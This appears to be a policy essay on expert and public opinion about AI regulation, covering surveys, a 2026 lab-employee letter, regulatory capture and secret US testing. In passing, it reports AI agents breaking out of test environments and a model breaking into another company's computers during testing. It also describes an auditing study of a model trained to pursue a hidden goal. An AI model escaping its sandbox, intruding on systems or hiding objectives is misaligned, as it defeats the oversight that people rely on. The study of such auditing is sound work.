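|---|---|---|
| More worried that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 56% | About 60% |
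| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Very or extremely concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
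| Very or extremely concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |

The experts were 39 percentage points more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit the country, but almost as likely as the public to fear that regulation would be too weak. Enthusiasm for AI evidently does not make people oppose regulation. An expert who expects AI to improve medicine, for example, might want safety rules because an accident could delay that progress.

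The experts disagreed more with each other about companies than they did with the public. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The overall figure therefore depends on how many of each took part. If the two groups had been the only ones in the survey and equal in size, the figure would have been

(60% + 39%) / 2 ≈ 50%

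instead of 55%. A sample drawn mainly from companies would make experts look considerably more trusting than the public. The two groups had similar levels of confidence in the government, so an expert's employer seems to matter mainly for opinions about that kind of employer.

These results also predate Donald Trump's return to the presidency. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI while Joe Biden was in office. By June 2026, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to support federal security testing. Experts may also have changed their minds about the government, particularly after it took Anthropic's models off the market without publishing its criteria.

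### What technical researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a more technical and international group, which researchers at University College London (UCL) ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from 165,226 who had written papers in an online archive. About 7.6% responded, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4% of those invited. Of these, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The survey was only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

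Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54% of these researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. In an official British survey from 2023, 28% of the public saw more risks than benefits.

The researchers and the British public differed mostly over AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups' top three choices from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

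Four in ten of the researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured it. This suggests they were more cautious than their optimism alone would imply. It does not show that they wanted a slowdown, because someone could oppose maximum speed and still be content with the pace in 2024.

UCL also asked the researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% mentioned existential risk (human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster). O'Donovan and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology. But that category leaves out related concerns. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% named superintelligent or sentient AI, and smaller groups named general safety or the loss of human agency. All these categories together account for at most 12% of answers, about half the share who worried most about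 people using AI maliciously, wrongly or too much (nearly 25%).

Researchers appear much more worried about extinction when asked a different question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of various outcomes. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

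Both results could be accurate. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction at some point may still worry most about fraud that is already happening. Similarly, many voters who say extinction is likely do not treat AI as a priority. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such forecasts because doing so implies that researchers have special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the forecasting survey focuses on existential risk.

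Low response rates are a problem for both kinds of survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the forecasting survey. She suspects that people who answer are more often junior or keen to make their views known, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Because UCL's final sample included so few of the people it invited, even a modest difference between those who answered and those who did not could change the results.

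Researchers' worries affect the kind of oversight body that would satisfy them. A regulator that dealt with disinformation or misuse of personal data would mostly monitor finished products and their users, while one that dealt with loss of control would need access to companies' laboratories during training. Most of the worries researchers named in 2024 fitted the first kind of body better, but they answered two years before AI agents broke out of their test environments.

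Most of the experts UCL surveyed also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would make oversight harder, although UCL did not define the term. If anyone can download a model, other researchers can freely examine it, but a regulator could not recall it. Many people who object to the power of large AI companies may not have considered this drawback.

Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. This leaves open whether the company or its engineers should answer for an accident. In a YouGov poll of the British public after the testing incidents of 2026, however, 56% said the company that built and deployed the AI system was most responsible, and only 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers.

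### Which institutions researchers trusted in 2019

A 2019 survey asked 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook (now Meta).

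In Zhang and Dafoe's survey a year earlier, by contrast, the US military was among the institutions the American public trusted most to develop AI. Researchers and the public seem to have disagreed more about particular institutions than about the need to manage AI carefully. More than eight in ten Americans supported careful management, according to MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don’t trust anyone to do it*.

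Part of the gap may reflect nationality, since the researchers came from many countries and a German or Indian scientist has less reason than an American to trust the US military. Researchers may also trust scientific organisations because they resemble their own workplaces. Their trust in international organisations is relevant to proposals for an AI inspectorate, but they expressed it before governments had proposed one in any detail.

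The same researchers strongly supported more work on AI safety, and a majority wanted machine-learning institutions to review research for possible harm before publication. In effect, they accepted review by their colleagues, which demands less of them than review by a government agency that could stop them from publishing.

### A survey of governance specialists

Governance specialists are the group most likely to have thought about outside audits, licensing and inspection. In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, invited 92 of them from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how far they agreed with each of 50 practices that leading AI developers might adopt.

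Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed that developers should have outsiders audit their models. The same share supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, red teaming (in which experts try to make a model misbehave), and restrictions on how customers may use models.

This result is weak evidence about AI experts in general, because the survey was meant for people who already worked on these problems and were therefore likely to favor safeguards. Respondents also judged each practice separately, so they could support all 50 without deciding which were worth the money and effort. The agree/disagree format may have raised the figures further.

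The result is more useful as a guide to what specialists consider the minimum. Specialists at AI companies agreed with the practices slightly more, on average, than those in universities or civil society. So they already accepted outside audits in principle three years before the White House accord. But they were saying what developers should do, and someone can think a company should hire an auditor without wanting the law to require it.

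### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A more recent sign of opinion inside the companies is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

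The signatories of an open letter by frontier lab employees worry that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the results. They argue that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to the text quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

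The signatories of the letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter does not name a body that would decide when to slow down, so people who want an international inspectorate could sign it, as could people who only want better ways to verify an agreement between companies.

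An open letter shows who is willing to sign it, but not how common their view is. Suppose the companies had 20,000 employees working on AI. The 1,324 signatories would then be

1,324 / 20,000 ≈ 7%

of the total. The remaining 93% would include people who disagreed, people who agreed but did not want to sign, and people who never saw the letter. A survey of a random sample of employees could tell these groups apart.

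The signatories' identities are more informative than their number. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing. The signature of Zhao, a senior scientist at Meta, is more informative because he evidently held a different view from his employer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the same day that the discourse from rival laboratories was full of "doom".

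Critics doubted both the plan and the motives behind it. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the leaders who signed "could just stop". David Sacks made a similar argument in September. This objection is stronger against chief executives, who control their companies' pace, than against engineers.

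### Company leaders for and against a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him. They shared his concern but disagreed about what to do, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*.

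Altman said that a company's safety promises should not depend on what others do. He was willing to slow down or stop if safety could not keep ahead of capability, but he thought some accidents were inevitable and stressed the need to report and learn from them, as 母 (2026) reported in *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天*. His chief scientist, Pachocki, sounded more worried. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

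Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's advanced chips, is the most prominent opponent. He told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030 and called warnings of catastrophe irresponsible (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang considers safety an engineering problem and wants authorities to apply existing laws before making new ones. He suspects that companies asking for a slowdown really want relief from laws that already bind them.

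In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) contrasted this position with Huang's earlier advice that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two positions are compatible because Huang objects to an industry-wide slowdown and to new laws, but not to a company pausing its own work when something goes wrong. He repeated the advice in mid-September.

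Zuckerberg wrote in September that laboratories have a market incentive to work on alignment, because people will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions and companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He argued that any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and had not asked rivals to do the same, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety*.

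This argument works best for failures that customers notice. Customers may abandon an assistant that books the wrong flight, but they might not know that an unreleased model had broken into another company's computers during a test. Liability has limits too, since no company could pay for the worst disasters.

Zuckerberg is also more afraid of concentrated power than of rogue AI. In an August manifesto, he argued that neither the government nor a few companies should control too much of the technology, and warned that government intervention could give China the advantage, according to The Week's *Meta*. A licensing agency would worry him on both counts, because it might let officials make the decisions and leave only the largest companies able to comply.

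| Leader | Pace of development | Who should check the models |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies should slow down together | Outside evaluators, and an agency that can block a model |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Backed Amodei's call | A body that reviews models before launch |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slow down or stop if safety cannot keep up | An international forum that sets standards for testing |
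| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should set its own pace | Independent evaluators that companies engage themselves |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | As fast as is safe, with pauses if a company loses control | Independent testers similar to financial auditors, under existing law |

All five have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia earns more when companies train more models. The investor Michael Burry argued that a slowdown would protect the leading laboratories from competitors, and that calling a product dangerously powerful is good publicity before a share sale. Meta would gain if customers chose its models over those of rivals that held back.

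These leaders' financial interests make their predictions weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, but do not prove that the leaders are insincere. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Altman and Amodei worried publicly about dangerous AI in the 2010s, before they had today's products to protect. The leaders' statements are more informative where people with opposing interests agree, and all of these leaders accept some form of outside testing or common testing standards. They disagree mainly about whether anyone should be able to overrule a company after the tests.

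### Whether the gap concerns risk, trust or the choice of body

Experts and the public differ most over how much good AI will do. They largely agree about disinformation, cybercrime and the misuse of data, though the public is much more worried about losing jobs. Campaigning for an oversight body by describing only AI's dangers might therefore irritate many technical researchers who would otherwise support it.

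Trust explains less of the gap between experts and the public. In Pew's 2024 surveys, the public was 9 points more likely than the experts to lack confidence in the government, and 4 points more likely to lack confidence in companies. Both differences are smaller than the 21-point gap between university and company experts on confidence in companies. Like the public, experts want more regulation but doubt that the government can provide it.

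*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that AI researchers and members of the public gave different answers on who should make sure people use AI safely. Researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream", when people are already using the technology, rather than "upstream", when scientists decide what to develop, so they would probably not give much support to a citizens' panel with a say over training runs.

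Experts and the public may also differ on international bodies. Machine-learning researchers trusted them highly in 2019, whereas only about a fifth of Americans picked one in Navigator Research's 2026 poll. The two surveys are seven years apart and used different questions, so the size of this gap is unknown. Asking both groups about the same list of bodies, with the same powers, would be a much better test.

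The public more clearly wants a body with real powers. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey, 89% called independent regulation of AI important. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that, in the same survey, 85% wanted the government or regulators to be able to remove harmful AI tools from public access, and 82% wanted mandatory safety testing. In YouGov's survey, 61% supported stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, and 24% favoured industry self-regulation.

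Amodei's proposals are closer to these views than Huang's or Zuckerberg's. Well-paid professionals in the seven-country experiment also preferred government rules to company rules, more strongly than other participants did. Huang and Zuckerberg would accept independent evaluators but let companies decide when to stop. But in Verasight's survey, few Americans wanted companies to have the final say on safety.

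## Fears about handing over oversight, and the safeguards proposed

If companies do not have the final say on AI safety, another body must, and that body could fail too. It might come to serve the industry, or the government might use it to reward friends or punish critics. Its experts might make decisions that voters cannot change. It might also be too weak to find problems while the public assumes that somebody is in control.

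Most surveys measure people's general trust in governments, companies and experts to handle AI. Detailed accounts of how an oversight body can go wrong come mainly from economists, political scientists and people who work on AI policy.

### Why regulators come to serve an industry

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry that wins a subsidy has to share it with every new firm, so established firms would rather have the government keep new firms out. Licensing does this well because operating without a licence is illegal.

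Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since it was created in 1938. American trucking companies needed a federal licence to operate across state lines. Thousands applied, but the number in business fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even though they were carrying far more freight.

Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses very little. Stigler estimated that limits on oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion a year. Divided among about 200 million people, that is

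$5 billion / 200 million = $25 each

Few people will study oil policy to save $25, while an oil company with millions at stake will hire lobbyists. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the oil companies.

Stigler expected large and urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier than others, but his evidence was mixed and he admitted that his results were not robust. A retrospective in ProMarket says he overclaimed by presenting capture as the rule. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, takes the milder view that a rule can protect the public and still favour large firms. Drug trials, for instance, keep dangerous medicines off the market but cost more than many small companies can afford.

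David Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan closely follows Stigler's argument. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also expects pressure from other groups, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers whose work AI threatens. A regulator that gave in to them might block useful AI in the name of safety.

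### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how capture can happen without bribery or any attempt to exclude competitors. The FAA, which certifies American aircraft, does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate. Under a programme that began in 2005, selected Boeing employees checked designs on the agency's behalf while still on Boeing's payroll. They were supposed to handle familiar, low-risk parts so that the FAA's own engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

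This division of labour depended on Boeing telling the FAA which parts were new and critical. The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. In 2013 an employee acting for the FAA agreed to a plan not to present MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that presenting it as new would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training.

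Boeing had a serious warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation. Boeing did not deal with the concerns properly, and the FAA did not hear about them. Faulty readings and repeated activation both contributed to the crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

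Part of the explanation is that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA felt pressured. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In several cases they also had no legal duty to pass the information on. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. The agency's penalties were also small. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of violations, about 0.015% of its gross profit over the period when most of them occurred.

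The committee called this regulatory capture in a report written by its Democratic staff. A panel of outside safety specialists was more favourable, finding the FAA's certification process effective and opposing its dismantling, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The FAA had delegated work for more than 50 years, during which flying became much safer, so delegation does not always end in capture. Delegation is riskier for AI because regulators have less independent knowledge with which to check a company's claims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, and that these companies have their own interests.

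Congress responded to the crashes by tightening the rules on delegation. A House bill on GovInfo has sections on limiting delegation, disclosing safety-critical information, restricting employment and protecting whistleblowers. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it at makers of large aircraft. But the Senate Commerce Committee later reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was investigating continued undue pressure.

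A duty to disclose could also work for AI. A law could require engineers to send certain test results, such as an agent leaving its test environment, straight to the regulator, even if their managers thought the results unimportant. This would remove the discretion that kept the 10-second result from the FAA. However, officials would have to sort through many trivial reports, and companies would have to share more of their secrets.

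### What specialists fear in AI policy

The main finding of *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was that AI policy experts worry more about companies weakening the rules than about companies using strict rules against competitors. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers counted influence as regulatory capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public interest, so a company that gave officials good advice would not qualify.

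Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three interviews covered using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought regulatory barriers mattered little when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, since few new firms could afford one anyway.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 | Arguing that rules would lose the race with China |
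| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting the people who build AI as the only real experts |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Shaping news coverage that officials read |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The numbers reflect which channels the experts considered important and don't measure how often companies succeeded. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could only guess how a regulator there would behave.

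Later research covers more cases but has a similar limit. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news articles about major AI events. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture and techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can document attempts to influence a policy, but they are much weaker evidence of what the policy would otherwise have been.

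Many Americans are similarly suspicious of the rules that AI companies propose for themselves, as Verasight found in June 2026.

Wei and colleagues recommend developing technical expertise within government, funding AI research and civil society independently of companies, and requiring more openness about lobbying. The main obstacle is money. One expert said some government posts had no funding unless a third party paid for them. A regulator hiring its own engineers would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in the world.

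### Secret or partisan use of the power to block models

An agency that can keep a dangerous model off the market can also block a harmless one to punish its developer or help a rival. Honest officials can explain which danger justified their decision, but if the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell an honest decision from a favour.

The American government's testing framework is a clear example of such secrecy, although it does not prove abuse. On 4 August 2026 officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that other companies might avoid the voluntary reviews because they knew too little about them. Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains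 hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the US government's AI evaluation framework on 7 August and later sued four federal bodies for it. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the nonprofit argued that the government could influence which models reach the public and who gets access to them. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

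Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text and legal basis, the names of the "trusted partners" that could get early access, and the terms on which companies joined a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The records came to 60 pages and included the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

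The White House says national-security tests may contain classified information, and some secrecy is reasonable because publishing the exact tests could help hackers and let developers train their models to pass. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* suggests that the government could keep those details secret and still publish which models it covers and what criteria it applies. A definition of "covered model" would be of little use to a hacker, but it would help developers see whether they were being treated the same as their rivals.

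In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he had started to lead CAISI, the government's testing centre. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The models' hacking ability may well have justified the controls. But because the criteria are secret and CAISI isn't publishing its assessments, the public can't check whether a company on better terms with the White House would have faced the same controls.

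For people in other countries, the danger is that one state controls a technology they depend on. The June ban on foreign use of Fable 5 affected people who have no vote in American elections. A Canadian hospital that had built its record system around the model, for instance, could have lost access to it overnight. An international body would give other countries a say, but it could also abuse its power. This fear does not seem decisive for most Americans, since most voters in the University of Maryland's 2024 survey backed an international AI agency after reading a warning about such abuse.

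The safeguard usually proposed is a law that lists the permitted reasons for blocking a model, requires officials to publish their decision, and ends the restriction after a few weeks unless a court extends it. Adam Conner has proposed something similar. Such a law would slow the government down in a real emergency, and judges would sometimes have to examine evidence in secret. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance has worked this way since 1979. It normally heard only the government's side, and rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications up to 2012. A court reviewing an AI ban should do better if it also hears from the developer, but this depends on the developer being willing to challenge a government that may be an important customer.

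### Experts whom voters cannot dismiss

Protecting a regulator from politicians also makes it harder for voters to control. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, explains why politicians give up power. A company considering building a power station needs to know that a later government will not force electricity prices below the company's costs to win votes. Ministers cannot guarantee this because their successors can change the policy. An independent regulator makes the commitment more believable because politicians cannot easily overrule it.

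An AI regulator could similarly reassure developers that the safety criteria were unlikely to change after the next election, and the public that a president could not order the approval of a popular model just before one. But Majone points out that elected politicians cannot pass on their legitimacy along with their powers. This matters most when a decision is not purely technical. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, but whether a chance of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable in return for faster medical research is a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority.

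Majone found that British regulators in the 1990s often lacked both independence and accountability. Regulators of the privatised utilities kept important facts about prices and costs from the public, and English law discouraged them from giving reasons because that would have made their decisions easier for courts to review. The first head of the water pollution regulator resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. Majone would make regulators explain and defend their decisions rather than make them less independent. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* similarly argues that unelected bodies fit better with a view of democracy as a system of checks on power than with one based on representation.

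The public seems less worried about experts than political scientists are, since independent experts do well in polls about who should regulate AI. But few people in Nesta's British survey would leave decisions about AI in public services to technical specialists.

Lay members are the most direct way to bring other values into the decision. Britain's fertility regulator, which licenses research on human embryos, must have a chair and deputy chair from outside the field, and at least half its members must be neither doctors nor scientists involved in such work. An AI regulator could do the same, and citizens' assemblies suggest that some people would want it to. But lay members depend on the staff to tell them what a test result means. They would need their own advisers, or they might approve whatever the experts recommended.

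Fixed terms protect members from dismissal, but how well they work depends on their length. On a five-member commission with staggered five-year terms, one seat becomes vacant each year, so a president can appoint a majority within three years. With seven members and 14-year terms, as at the US Federal Reserve, one seat becomes vacant every two years, so a president normally gets two appointments in a four-year term, though early resignations can add more. The drawback of long terms is that someone appointed in 2027 for their knowledge of AI would still be serving in 2041. Fixed terms also work only if the law prevents early dismissal. In 1935, the Supreme Court restricted the president's power to dismiss commissioners, but the Trump administration has challenged that protection.

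Requiring a regulator to publish its reasons is easier and probably more useful. If it has to explain why it blocked one model and approved another, outsiders can compare the two decisions and spot favouritism or poor science. Writing the reasons takes time, and the regulator would have to remove dangerous details, but it can usually publish a short version.

Court review gives those reasons some force, because a judge can cancel a decision that goes beyond the law or ignores the evidence. Judges are not AI experts, so they are better at checking whether a regulator followed its own rules than whether a model is safe. Majone describes how American courts began to demand increasingly elaborate records from regulators after environmental regulation grew in the 1960s and 1970s. An AI regulator that had to prepare for a lawsuit over every update to its tests could fall behind the models it was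 testing.

### A body that finds nothing

An oversight body that cannot do its job can also do harm, because investors, customers and politicians may relax if they think somebody is checking. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud is an example. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him and carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff never independently verified that his trades existed. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the agency had examined his business.

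A simple calculation shows how little a weak inspection is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and *d* the chance that inspectors detect such a flaw if it is there. If they never raise false alarms, the chance that a model still has the flaw after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the risk of a flaw before inspection, *p*, is 20%. After a clean report from inspectors who detect 90% of flaws, the risk falls to 2.4%. If they detect 10%, it is still 18.4%, so people learn almost nothing from their report. The public can't see the detection rate, *d*, and may wrongly treat both reports as equally reassuring.

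The American framework has this problem as well. CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of the company's Astra model "productive". But outsiders do not know what the reviewers tested or how likely they were to find a flaw, so they have little reason to feel safer. Many Americans may also be hard to reassure. In the same report, CBS News cited a poll in which nearly two-thirds said government policy would probably not make sure that people use AI appropriately. The poll shows low expectations rather than fear that a weak regulator could make things worse, a concern that comes mainly from specialists.

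One remedy is to test the inspectors. In 2015 undercover agents got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. For AI, testers could give inspectors a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, without access to its weights or training data.

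Regular tests of this kind would give the public an estimate of *d* and give Congress evidence about whether inspectors needed more access. They would also cost money and take up staff time, because somebody would have to build convincing flawed models. A careless developer could also learn from a low score that it was unlikely to get caught.

### Safeguards that work against each other

Several of these safeguards reduce one danger by increasing another.

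| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Secondments from AI companies | False reassurance, because staff know where to look | Capture, because staff may favour their old employers |
| A long ban on joining the industry afterwards | Capture | False reassurance, because fewer good engineers apply |
| Publishing every test in full | Abuse by the government | False reassurance, because developers can train models to pass |
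| Protection from dismissal | Abuse by the government | Lack of accountability to voters |
| Court review | Abuse by the government, and unaccountable experts | Capture, because companies can afford to sue |

Court review can favour companies because they have a strong reason to challenge a refusal, while few people have the money or legal standing to challenge an approval. A regulator that wants to avoid lawsuits may therefore approve too much. Congress could reduce this imbalance by letting states or public-interest groups challenge approvals, but that would cause more lawsuits and delay.

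Secondments, in which a company lends its staff to the government, are the hardest case. Engineers from a leading developer may be the only people who know how its kind of model tends to fail, but they may expect to return to the company and be reluctant to embarrass it. They can also influence policy without meaning to. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Experts may be preventing bad laws, or they may have absorbed the industry's view of what is reasonable.

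A regulator that refused to hire from the industry would depend on what companies chose to tell it, as the FAA did with MCAS. Dismissing people for where they used to work, as some officials believe happened at CAISI, would let a government remove experts for political reasons and call it a precaution against capture. A more limited rule would let seconded engineers design and run tests, but not decide whether to approve a model or work on their own employer's products. They would be testing competitors' models, so the regulator would have to protect those companies' secrets and watch for unfairly harsh reports. It would also need enough permanent staff to check the engineers' work.
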